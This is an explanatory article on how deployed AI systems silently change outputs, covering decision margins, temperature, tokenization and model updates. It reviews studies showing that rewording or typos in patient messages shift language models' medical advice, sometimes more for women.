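# Detecting silent output changes and input-sensitivity failures in deployed AI systems

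## How a small change can flip an AI system's output

An artificial intelligence (AI) system turns an input, such as a typed question, a scan or a row of laboratory values, into an output that somebody acts on, such as advice, a label, a risk score or an alert. The output can change for reasons unrelated to the case. Two patients with the same complaint may word it differently and get different advice, someone may have altered the scan, or the supplier may have replaced the model overnight. Ordinary software tends to crash or show an error message when it breaks, and operators watch for outages, slow responses and error counts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioner literature, describes how systems that learn from data can fail silently, harming users without raising a software error. This can happen because their behaviour depends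 on learned parameters, incoming data and the operating environment as well as on code.

A *silent output change* is a change in a system's output that nothing on the user's screen reveals. An *input-sensitivity failure* occurs when an input change that should not matter to the decision produces a materially different output. Most input-sensitivity failures are silent, because a patient who submits one wording never learns what answer another wording would have produced. Silent changes can also occur when the input stays the same, for example when a model update alters the answer. Deciding what counts as "materially" different and what "should not matter" requires judgement. Adding "I am pregnant" to a question about a drug should change the answer, but moving a comma should not, and a reply that differs only in its greeting is not a failure.

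### One message, from the patient portal to the screen

Hospitals already use language models to draft answers to patients. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt template, a fixed set of instructions to which the software added the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. GPT-4 then wrote a draft. Clinicians saw the patient's message and the draft, and in 58% of 919 replies they started from the draft rather than a blank reply. They had no access to the prompts, and the hospital's agreement with Epic, the vendor of its record system, bars it from publishing them.

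Both models are old now, but the arrangement is common. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of such drafts between 2023 and 2025. The live pilots ran mainly inside Epic's software, often with GPT-4 and some local customisation.

Suppose a patient writes to a system of this kind: "I started the new blood pressure tablets on Monday and I get dizzy when I stand up. Can this wait until my appointment on Thursday?" The classifier files the message under medications, and the software inserts the message and the chart data into the matching template. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with a number. The model uses this sequence to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The vocabulary has between 32,000 and 152,000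 entries, according to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For a token i with score z(i), and with the sum running over all tokens j in the vocabulary,

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the system picks its next token. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, concentrating the probability on the top-scoring tokens. Above zero, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, sometimes only from the top few, as *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) explains. At zero, it takes the top-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding. The Dutch hospital ran GPT-4 at temperature zero for reproducibility.

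Some providers also return the logarithm of a token's probability, called its logprob. At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' logprobs equals the difference between their scores, so an outsider with access to logprobs can calculate how close the second-highest-scoring token was to the highest.

The software appends the chosen token to the text, runs the model again for the next one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The clinician reads "You should call us today". The screen doesn't show that another word nearly appeared instead of "call". It also doesn't show the *serving stack*, which is everything besides the model's weights that shapes an output: system prompt, settings, routing, software and hardware. If the classifier had filed the message under "general", GPT-4 would have received different instructions, and the patient would have had no way of knowing.

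A small change in a risk score can determine whether an alert appears. The Epic Sepsis Model version 2 estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals have implemented it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It combines 66 features through a large set of decision trees. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the system gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and shows an alert once the score passes a threshold set by the health system. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. At that threshold, a rise in a patient's score from 24 to 26 sets off an alert. A change in one laboratory value could move the score across the threshold if the value crosses a branching point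 in a few of the trees. The hospital could also change which patients set off alerts by moving the threshold, even if every score stayed the same.

### Three comparisons

Finding out whether an output would have been different requires a second output to compare it with. Three kinds of comparison can be used, each to answer a separate question.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What varies | What a different output indicates |
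|---|---|---|---|
| Two equivalent inputs at one time | The system | Wording, spelling, order or layout | An input-sensitivity failure |
| A clean and a tampered input | The system | An alteration that someone made on purpose | Successful tampering |
| One input at two times | The input | The model or its serving stack, often unknown to the user | A change in the system, or chance |

A *flip* is a case where the decision differs between the two sides of a pair. A *harmful flip* is one where the decision goes from right to wrong. The *flip rate* is the share of paired cases that flip.

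Results do not carry over from one row of the table to another. A low flip rate under everyday typing errors is little evidence that a system resists tampering, because an attacker searches for the most damaging alteration. Comparing equivalent inputs also requires someone competent to confirm that they are equivalent. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) traces part of the measured sensitivity to prompts that fail to specify the task and the permitted answers. A clinic that tests with bare questions may therefore find more flips than its full template would produce.

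Comparing a system's outputs over time is possible only if the earlier outputs still exist. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists unannounced updates by a model's provider as a type of failure that operators take 24 hours to several weeks to discover. In its example, from March 2023, developers reported that GPT-4 followed instructions differently and wrote code in another style, although nobody had announced a new version.

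All three comparisons need a baseline called the *noise floor*, which is the share of cases that flip when the unchanged system runs the same input again. If 3% of cases flip on a rerun and 5% flip after rewording, most of the apparent effect of the rewording is noise.

### The margin

Return to the draft reply at the moment when it consists of the words "You should". Two tokens lead, "call" with a score of 5.00 and "wait" with 4.95, and the rest lie far enough below to ignore. The distance between the chosen output's score and the runner-up's is the *margin*, here 0.05. (For the sepsis model the margin is the distance from the score to the alert threshold.) Now some small *perturbation*, meaning a small, defined change to the input such as a typo or a reworded sentence, raises the score of "wait" by 0.10 and leaves "call" alone. The effect depends on the temperature:

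| Temperature | Probability of "wait" before | Probability of "wait" after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 0 | never chosen | always chosen |

At temperature 1, the shift is so slight that a tester would need thousands of drafts to establish it. At temperature 0, the same shift reverses the advice in every draft. A low temperature therefore makes reruns of the same input agree, but it does not protect the output from a change in the input. Raising the temperature to 1 does not solve this, since two reruns of the unaltered message would already disagree on this word about half the time, and that variation would hide the effect of the change.

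At temperature zero, the output flips when the runner-up gains more on the leader than the margin between them. A perturbation that raises both scores equally has no effect on the output. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out how this affects flip rates across sets of decisions, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. Perturbations narrowed small margins about as often as they widened them, so only about half of the shifts could cause a flip. For small shifts, the flip rate is therefore roughly half the average shift multiplied by the density of margins near zero, which means that a system with fewer near ties flips less often under shifts of the same size. If that density is 10% of decisions per unit of score and the average shift is 0.1, about 0.5% of decisions flip.

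Near ties are common. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same question at temperature zero under different hardware and batch configurations. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at that word. Rounding alone had erased a lead of almost six percentage points. Many models compute in a 16-bit number format, and Felicio reports that their scores are then rounded to steps of 0.0625 to 0.25, which are larger than the margin between "call" and "wait". In Felicio's measurements, the top two tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps. Served models can therefore depart from the rule, stated in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), that greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, even though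 the rule holds mathematically.

Du and colleagues compared margins by running TinyLlama, a small open model, in two number formats on 100 school mathematics problems. The outputs diverged on 59 of them. At the step where the outputs diverged, the median margin was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases it was exactly zero. In matched cases where the outputs agreed, the median margin was about 5.9.

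A wide margin shows that an output is hard to change, but the output may still be wrong. Many researchers read such scores as signs of confidence. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the score difference between two answers behaves like the internal quantity on which a decision is based, or may be only a heuristic score. It derives testable predictions from a statistical theory of how such a quantity, confidence and behaviour should be related.

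### How small changes reach the score

A change that looks negligible to a person can move a score by more than the margin, because the input has many parts and the effects of changing them add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the classic account, using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each of n inputs changes by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, and if the weights have an average size of m, the total rise is ε × m × n.

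Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and each pixel changes by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. Each change moves the score by only 0.00004 on average, but if every change has the same sign as its weight, together they raise the score by 0.4, eight times the margin between "call" and "wait". With random signs, most of the changes would cancel, and if the weights are all of similar size, the typical total is 0.004, a hundred times smaller. Random noise is therefore a poor stand-in for tampering, which coordinates the changes across pixels.

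Goodfellow and colleagues tested coordinated changes on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with 1.6% error. The changes raised the error to 99%, but they were visible, at up to a quarter of the brightness range. The researchers argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them from largely linear pieces to make training easier. The argument is sound for linear classifiers. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) repeats it more cautiously, describing a high number of input dimensions as "a potential cause" of adversarial examples.

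*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) applies the linear approximation to reworded prompts. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. The change in the next token's logprob is approximately the gradient (how steeply the logprob responds to each of those numbers) multiplied by the difference between the two prompts' hidden states. The length of the gradient times the length of that difference therefore caps the change. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, and the cap rose with it. An image classifier, by contrast, draws pictures of the same object closer together as it processes them.

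A high cap permits a large change but does not prove that one occurs. A further experiment provides better evidence, because forcing the two hidden states to coincide at a chosen layer reduced the measured sensitivity. The template also typically influenced the scores more than the question inside it, which matters for a hospital whose clinicians cannot see the template. All the models tested were small and open, with at most 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current commercial systems remains unknown.

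### Typing errors and tokens

A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but changing one letter of a text can replace whole tokens. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is normally a single token. If someone types a third "s", the tokenizer splits the word in two, and one of the pieces, "sembly", is so rare that the model had little chance to learn what it means. A reader barely notices the typo, but the model receives a different sequence of numbers. *TokSuite* (2025) compared tokenizers and found that those keeping whole words as single tokens tend to suffer more from such errors than those using smaller pieces, whose segmentation stays more consistent.

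The effect of a typo depends heavily on which word contains it. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested BERT, an early language model that is tiny by today's standards, on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. One typo in the word with the most influence on the score cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while one in the word with the least influence cut it only to 91.7%. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that typos affect larger models less, but still affect them.

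### One changed word steers the rest

A language model computes each token from all the text before it, including what it has already written, so after "You should wait" it is likely to give a reason for waiting. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how single tokens affect GPT-3.5's final answers. They went back to each token in an answer, substituted plausible alternatives and had the model finish the text many times. In one question about an actress, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer until the 34th token, where the text named Mia Sara instead. After that, nearly every continuation ended with the wrong name. Such sudden shifts appeared in none of the 30 answers on a coin-flip puzzle, about 43% of those on a general knowledge exam, and 63% of those on a letter puzzle. Some occurred at words or punctuation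 marks that looked harmless.

A longer output has more tokens at which a flip can occur. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of diverging, the probability of at least one divergence is about 5% in 50 tokens, about 39% in 500 tokens (1 − 0.999^500), and over 99% in 5,000 tokens. Models that write out their reasoning easily reach 5,000 tokens.

The 0.1% figure is lower than the rates measured in practice. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared outputs at temperature zero when a server processed a request alone and when it processed the same request with others. Across five open models, between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, counting only up to the point where the two outputs first differed. At 0.3%, the formula gives a 78% chance of at least one change over 500 tokens. This is a rough estimate because the formula assumes that flips are independent, whereas they cluster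 at near ties, which are more common in some texts than others. In four of the models, correcting the output at an average of only 1 to 2.5 places per text restored the whole original.

However, an output's wording can change without changing the decision. On a set of programming tasks, Du and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters produced identical text in its two number formats only 26.2% of the time, yet the programs both passed or both failed in 97.6% of cases. On mathematics problems, where one wrong step spoils the result, 19% of the same model's answers changed between right and wrong. Counting every rewording as a flip would therefore greatly overstate the danger. The harm comes from changes to the decision itself, such as "call" becoming "wait", and researchers have begun to measure how often that happens in medical advice.

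### Why accuracy hides flips

Developers usually justify a new version of a system by its accuracy, but accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Two versions that are each 90% accurate on 1,000 yes-or-no cases make 100 errors each. If the errors fall on the same 100 cases, the versions agree on every case. If the versions share no errors, they disagree on 200 cases, with the old version right on 100 and the new version right on the other 100. If the errors were independent, the versions would disagree on about 180 cases.

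*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the share of cases on which two models disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the models are equally accurate, any lower rate of disagreement is possible. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows that when an upgrade raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, the two versions may differ on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%. In the worst case, the better model introduces new errors in 9% of cases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) named such errors negative flips, which are the harmful flips defined above.

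Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can change its answers without changing its accuracy much. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six compression methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The close balance between gains and losses is surprising, because most answers start out right and a wrong answer can be corrected only by switching to the one right option. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margin between the model's top two options. In the largest Llama 2 model, this margin on a general knowledge exam was 0.758 in probability when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore more likely to change: one form of 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of them, compared with 5.0% of the right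 ones. This difference roughly offsets the larger number of right answers.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 public evaluations of compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of these, at least 7.2% of the individual items had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a 198-question test, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right. A statistical test for a difference in accuracy correctly found none, even though about a third of the answers had changed. An exact balance is more likely to occur by chance with so few questions, and the model was an early community release.

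## Ordinary variation in wording and what it does to medical advice

Patients describe the same complaint in different ways. A patient who feels dizzy on new blood pressure tablets might write "I think I'm kind of dizzy", or "Oh god, I'm so dizzy!", or misspell half the message, and a nurse would take the same facts from each version. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typo. Researchers test whether such differences change medical advice by rewriting a case without changing its medical facts and comparing a model's answers to the two versions.

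### One message in nine versions

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, rewrote two sets of patient messages in nine ways. One set had 61 cancer cases, each with a chart summary and a patient's question, and the other had 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The researchers had removed cases in which the patient's sex matters medically, such as ovarian or prostate cancer. They used Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to change gender and tone, and simple text-replacement rules to make the other changes.

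GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered every version. Each model was prompted to act as a physician, decide whether it had enough information, and recommend treatment. Because the replies were free text, Llama-3-8B was used to extract three yes-or-no answers from each: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should get a medical resource, such as a test or a referral.

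Because the models ran at temperature 0.7, the researchers ran everything three times and subtracted the rate at which advice changed between reruns of the original. Their figures show changes above the noise floor, in percentage points, averaged over the four models:

| Alteration | Extra changes in advice on managing at home | Extra changes towards less care on that question |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 |
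| Uncertain language ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typos in 3% of characters | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Stray spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Colourful language had the largest effect. The uncertainty in the middle column is between 2.4 and 4.7 points either way, so the middle rows can't be ranked reliably, and the 1.0 for typos is indistinguishable from zero. Advice on visits changed less, by 0.9 to 5.4 points, as did advice on tests and referrals, by 0.3 to 6.9 points.

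Most of the extra changes were towards less care. For advice on managing at home, changes towards less care accounted for 4.6 points of the average 7.3-point increase. For advice on visits, they rose by 3.8 points, while all changes together rose by 2.8. If both rates count the same cases, changes towards more care must have been rarer than in plain reruns.

Some of these changes were mistakes. The researchers had clinicians' answers for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. Among these, altered messages led models to recommend home care to patients who needed more than that in about 4 more cases per 100 than reruns did. Overall accuracy on the messages stayed the same, so other errors must have become rarer. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase in wrong recommendations of home care.

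A further run at temperature zero is hard to interpret because Gourabathina and colleagues write that they assume no change between reruns of the original message, but they report a 24% rate of change for it. If 24% is the baseline, swapping the patient's gender added 8.5 points on the home-care question, colourful language added 1.5, and the five formatting changes added 1 point or less. That ranking differs from the one at temperature 0.7, so a clinic should not rely on either to decide which kinds of wording are safe to ignore.

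The researchers also had the models diagnose 1,333 cases, most of them from US medical licensing questions. Accuracy fell by 5.2 to 9.1 points across seven alterations and four formats. The average loss was 7.5 points when the model read a finished case description and 7.6 when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns. This suggests that the conversation itself added little, although the researchers conclude that it amplifies the problem. The losses were also surprisingly similar across alterations. On the written cases, accuracy fell by 7.7 points both when the text was converted to lowercase and when the patient's gender was swapped. Something that all the altered runs had in common may have contributed, and the published table contains no rerun of the unaltered cases that could rule this out.

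### The gender gap

Altered messages affected women's advice more than men's in several respects. When the researchers inserted stray spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for female patients than for male ones. Advice about whether to have a visit changed more often for women under most alterations, and the models more often dropped a visit that a woman needed. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but the models still wrongly told a larger share of women to stay at home.

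The researchers also found a gap after removing every gender marker from the text. They asked each model to guess the patient's gender and grouped the cases by the guess. The best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, but the advice still differed between patients guessed to be male and those guessed to be female. In the cancer cases, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it guessed to be female. This does not establish that the guess influenced the advice, since a model might equally guess "male" because a case sounds severe. The researchers list that possibility among the questions they want to study next.

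Their follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found less support for the gender gap. Most differences in accuracy between originally female and originally male patients were not statistically significant. The exception was MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, which was consistently less accurate for women on whether a visit was needed, both before and after the researchers swapped the patient's gender.

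### Physicians as a yardstick

Showing that a model changes its advice doesn't show whether a doctor would have changed it too. *Sense and Sensitivity* addresses this by asking physicians the same three questions. The researchers built 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases, which came from the earlier sources and a set of short clinical reasoning tests. GPT-4o produced up to four altered versions of each case, with the gender swapped, the gender removed, a colourful tone or an uncertain tone. The researchers varied the tone only in the Reddit posts and the cancer messages, because patients or a simulated patient had written those.

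Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience gave 7,356 sets of answers on 2,454 of the scenarios, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority view of three physicians on the original text served as the correct answer. Five models answered each scenario three times, and the majority answer counted.

On the original text, GPT-4o matched the correct answer in 91.7% of decisions, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. GPT-4o lost 10.11 points when the text used colourful language, even though the change was mild. The instructions allowed at most one or two intensifiers per sentence. For example, a patient whose arms hurt when sneezing now wrote that they "really sometimes hurt".

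Physicians' accuracy on the Reddit posts also fell, from 88.1% to 83.1% under colourful language, half of GPT-4o's loss on the same posts. It fell almost as much when only the patient's gender was changed (83.7%) or removed (83.5%). Such different alterations are unlikely to affect doctors equally, and a simpler explanation is that different doctors were answering. On the original text, each physician's own vote had helped decide the correct answer, whereas on an altered version the physicians were judged against colleagues. A second panel rating the original text would have measured the physicians' noise floor, but the researchers collected only three readings per scenario.

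They dealt with the problem in another way, by repeating the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority gave the same advice for both versions. Depending on the question and the alteration, this removed between 9% and 27% of the cases. The remaining cases gave these results:

| Who answered | Accuracy on all original cases | Average change after alteration, stable cases only | Question with the largest change |
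|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 | Tests and referrals, +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 | Visit, −6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 | Managing at home, −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 | Visit, −16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 | Visit, −22.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 | Managing at home, −3.7 |

The physicians' figure could hardly have changed much, since the researchers kept only the cases in which the majority answer stayed the same. The models' figures are more informative because they show advice getting worse where a panel of doctors saw no reason to change it. On these cases, GPT-4o's loss under colourful language shrinks to about 5.4 points, roughly half its earlier loss. Under uncertain language, its accuracy on visits fell from 96.0% to 86.6%.

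DeepSeek's large loss needs more cautious interpretation. On the stable cases, its accuracy on visits dropped from about 83% to about 61% under each of the four alterations, an average loss of 22.5 points. (The paper's summary table gives 12.5, which fits neither its detailed results nor the overall loss of 14.2.) Alterations as different as swapping "he" for "she" and adding "maybe" produced similar drops, and GPT-4o wrote all the altered texts, so the rewriting itself may have caused part of the drop. The benchmark has no control in which GPT-4o copies out the original unaltered, which would have tested this.

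MedGemma looks like the steadiest model, but a steady model isn't necessarily useful. Giving every patient the more common answer would have been right in 84% to 86% of cases, depending on the question, and MedGemma and DeepSeek both did worse than that on the original text. Llama's stability also comes partly from favoring one answer. A system that always recommended a visit would never change its answer, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates among patients who need a visit and those who do not, would be 0.5. Llama's balanced accuracy on visits was 0.69, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4o.

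### Too little care or too much

The two studies appear to have found changes in opposite directions. In the 2025 study, altered messages shifted the advice towards self-care. In the 2026 study, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, even on the original text, and the alterations often increased this tendency.

Both findings can describe the same flips, because the researchers counted different things. The earlier measure of reduced care compares a model's answers across wordings and counts every case in which it went from recommending more care to recommending less. The later measure compares the model's advice with physicians' judgments and counts care that the physicians thought unnecessary. Suppose 170 of 200 patients need a visit and a model initially advises all 200 correctly. If a change in wording then flips 10% of its answers at random, 17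 patients lose a visit they need and 3 gain one they do not. The total number of recommended visits falls from 170 to 156, while the rate of unnecessary visits among the 30 patients who need none rises from zero to 10%.

The format of the answers may also have contributed. In 2025, the models wrote free text in reply to an open request, and a reply that didn't mention a visit could easily be counted as advice against one. In 2026, the models answered a direct question about whether they suggested "a lab, test, imaging, specialist referral, or some other medical resource", which encourages a yes. The models also differed, and the colourful rewrites were much milder. The published results cannot separate these influences.

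The same type of rewriting led models to recommend more care in some cases and less in others. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the message said that the food was "possibly" spicy and that the patient "might" have diarrhoea and constipation, all five models began to recommend a test or referral they had not recommended before. A cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing. When the rewritten message described "some" difficulty and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and further tests. The physicians' majority advice stayed the same in both cases.

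Gourabathina and colleagues cautioned in 2025 that their results show that the advice is brittle, not that any particular alteration reliably pushes it in one direction. The later examples support this. A hospital therefore cannot fix the problem by making its system slightly more cautious, because that would help the patient who cannot swallow but also send more people with indigestion for tests.

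### Scores that mostly held

Joshi and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They altered texts by adding typos, substituting homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") and deleting words, at three levels of severity. GPT, Llama and BlueBERT, a smaller medical language model, classified the emotion in tweets and the disease in medical abstracts. GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. Out of 270 comparisons with the unaltered text, performance improved in 38 and fell by less than 5% in another 113, so 56% were "stable or improved". In 15 comparisons, it fell to less than half its original level.

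The text was often badly damaged. Even the lightest level of typos affected 10% of characters, over three times the rate in the 2025 study. The result is impressive given that damage, although the model could misread some words and still answer correctly. An abstract about heart disease mentions the heart many times, and the model had only three categories to choose from, while triage advice can depend on a single phrase.

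The 270 comparisons also cover only 72 distinct combinations of model, task and damage. Each classification run is counted four times, as accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (which combines precision and recall), and each question-answering run is counted three times. When each combination is counted once, 40 of the 72 are stable or improved, which is nearly the same proportion.

Counting improvements as robustness is more debatable, because an improved score means the outputs changed. Only 42% of the comparisons were stable in the strict sense. GPT was the least stable model, with 18 of its 99 comparisons stable. It accounted for 34 of the 38 improvements, some of which may have been slight, and 12 of the 15 collapses.

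Individual answers can flip even when a model's score or accuracy stays stable. The study therefore provides good evidence that ordinary typos seldom ruin a model's average performance on simple tasks, but little evidence about how often a model answers two spellings of the same message differently.

Deleting words did the most harm. In the 24 combinations where the researchers tried it, it produced 12 declines, 4 collapses and no improvements. Some of that is proper behaviour, because when half the words are missing, information that matters to the decision is probably missing too. A different answer in that case is not an input-sensitivity failure.

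### Changing the instructions around a case

Hospitals also vary the text that surrounds a patient's message. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) kept the medical facts fixed and changed the instructions. It tested DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B, three open models small enough to run on a single workstation. Such models appeal to hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own premises.

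Harada compared a neutral prompt with 20 variants that differed in features such as politeness, punctuation, tone, urgency or length. The prompts covered six invented emergencies, such as pneumonia progressing to sepsis, each of which unfolded in three steps. At every step, the model assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and to eight actions, including antibiotics, oxygen and transfer to intensive care.

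He measured the difference between two sets of probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities that the model gives to option i under the two prompts, and m(i) is their average, the distance is

D = √( ½ Σ p(i) log(p(i)/m(i)) + ½ Σ q(i) log(q(i)/m(i)) )

The Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities is zero when they are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, one when they have no option in common. If a model used to give antibiotics a probability of 60% and oxygen 40%, and now gives antibiotics 40% and oxygen 60%, the distance is 0.17 (0.14 with natural logarithms), and the model's first choice has changed from antibiotics to oxygen.

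The prompt affected the models' proposed actions more than their diagnoses. Average distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 for actions and from 0.10 to 0.26 for diagnoses, and were smaller for diagnoses in every combination of model and setting. By the last step, the top-ranked action differed from the one under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons.

Differences could build up as a case went on, because each model's input included the earlier conversation. With its ordinary instructions, Gemma changed its top action in 4% of comparisons at the first step, 21% at the second and 39% at the third. It would have looked very stable in a test that stopped after one exchange. DeepSeek's rate rose from 50% to 81%, then fell to 47%.

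Not all of these changes are failures. An instruction to avoid missing severe illness, or a statement that time is short, is a reason for a model's advice to change. A polite phrase is not, yet in one setting it changed gpt-oss's answers more than any other variant did. The switch rates also include changes that would have appeared if the same prompt had been rerun, because the models ran at temperature 0.2 and Harada did not subtract a noise floor from them. He also did not judge whether any answer was correct. A change in the top-ranked action can be harmless, because several of the eight actions go together in practice. A patient in septic shock, for example, may need oxygen, fluids and antibiotics within the same hour.

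With an added instruction meant to steady the answers, Gemma's rate of switching at the last step fell from 39% to 25%, but DeepSeek's rose from 47% to 53%. Software that adds checks around a model can reduce flips more systematically.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Researchers disagree about how much prompt sensitivity comes from the models and how much from their own methods. The text classification work described earlier traced part of it to prompts that leave the task or the permitted answers vague. Scoring can also contribute, because researchers have to turn each output into a decision before counting flips, and the count can depend on how they do it.

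In Harada's data, each model had to name its top action and give a probability for every action, and the two should agree. Gemma's agreed only 39% of the time by the last step under the ordinary instructions. Two readers, one using the named action and the other the probabilities, would often record different decisions from the same output, and so could count different flips. Up to 40% of gpt-oss's outputs at the last step broke the required format. Because a comparison needs two valid outputs, only 489 of its planned 1,080 comparisons remained in the setting with the steadying instruction. The missing 591 could have been more or less stable than those.

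A reference answer can also make scores misleading. Joshi and colleagues describe an abstract on gallbladder cancer that their dataset labels as a digestive disease. The model classified it as a neoplasm, meaning a tumour, which was medically reasonable but marked wrong. When the researchers garbled the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", they obscured the most important fact in the text, yet the score improved because the model answered "digestive system disease".

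In the 2025 study, a small language model labelled the replies, and Gourabathina and colleagues report that they checked its labels by hand. Subtracting the rerun rate would also remove most of the effect of random labelling errors, since those occur in reruns too, but it would not remove errors that occur when an emotional message changes the style of the reply and the labelling model mislabels it as a result.

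The 2026 study removed most scoring problems of this kind and still found sensitivity, so they cannot account for all of it. The prompt named the three decisions and allowed only yes or no, which made the answers hard to misread. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If a single run differs from a model's usual answer 5% of the time, a majority of three runs does so only about 0.7% of the time, and this noise would lower scores on both the original and the altered text. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on cases where the physicians' advice had not changed.

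Scoring can also hide sensitivity. That loss of 3.6 points is a net figure, so GPT-4o may have made more harmful flips than the figure shows, partly offset by corrections. The 2025 study avoided this problem by counting flips case by case.

All the variations in these four studies were artificial, a weakness that better scoring cannot fix. None of the studies compared messages from two real patients with the same complaint. Real messages differ in several ways at once, and an anxious patient may also leave out a symptom or mention an extra one. *Sense and Sensitivity* also concedes that getting the same yes or no from physicians for two versions of a message does not prove the versions are clinically equivalent. A doctor might recommend a visit in both cases but want one of the patients to come in sooner.

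### Whether newer models are steadier

A developer could object, with some justification, that the models in these experiments are out of date. The two studies by Gourabathina and colleagues used models from 2023 to 2025, and the newest of Harada's three, gpt-oss 20B, dates from August 2025. There is also some reason to expect progress, given the earlier finding that typos affect larger models less.

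Higher accuracy alone does not guarantee steadier advice, however. On the original cases in the 2026 study, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B were less than two points apart in accuracy, and Qwen was also good at distinguishing patients who needed a visit from those who did not. But on the stable cases Qwen lost 13.0 points, while GPT-4o lost 3.6. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the accuracy figures developers usually advertise. Release date was no better a guide among Harada's models, where the newest had both the highest rate of switching in any setting at the last step and the most invalid outputs. Those models are small, though, and the results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

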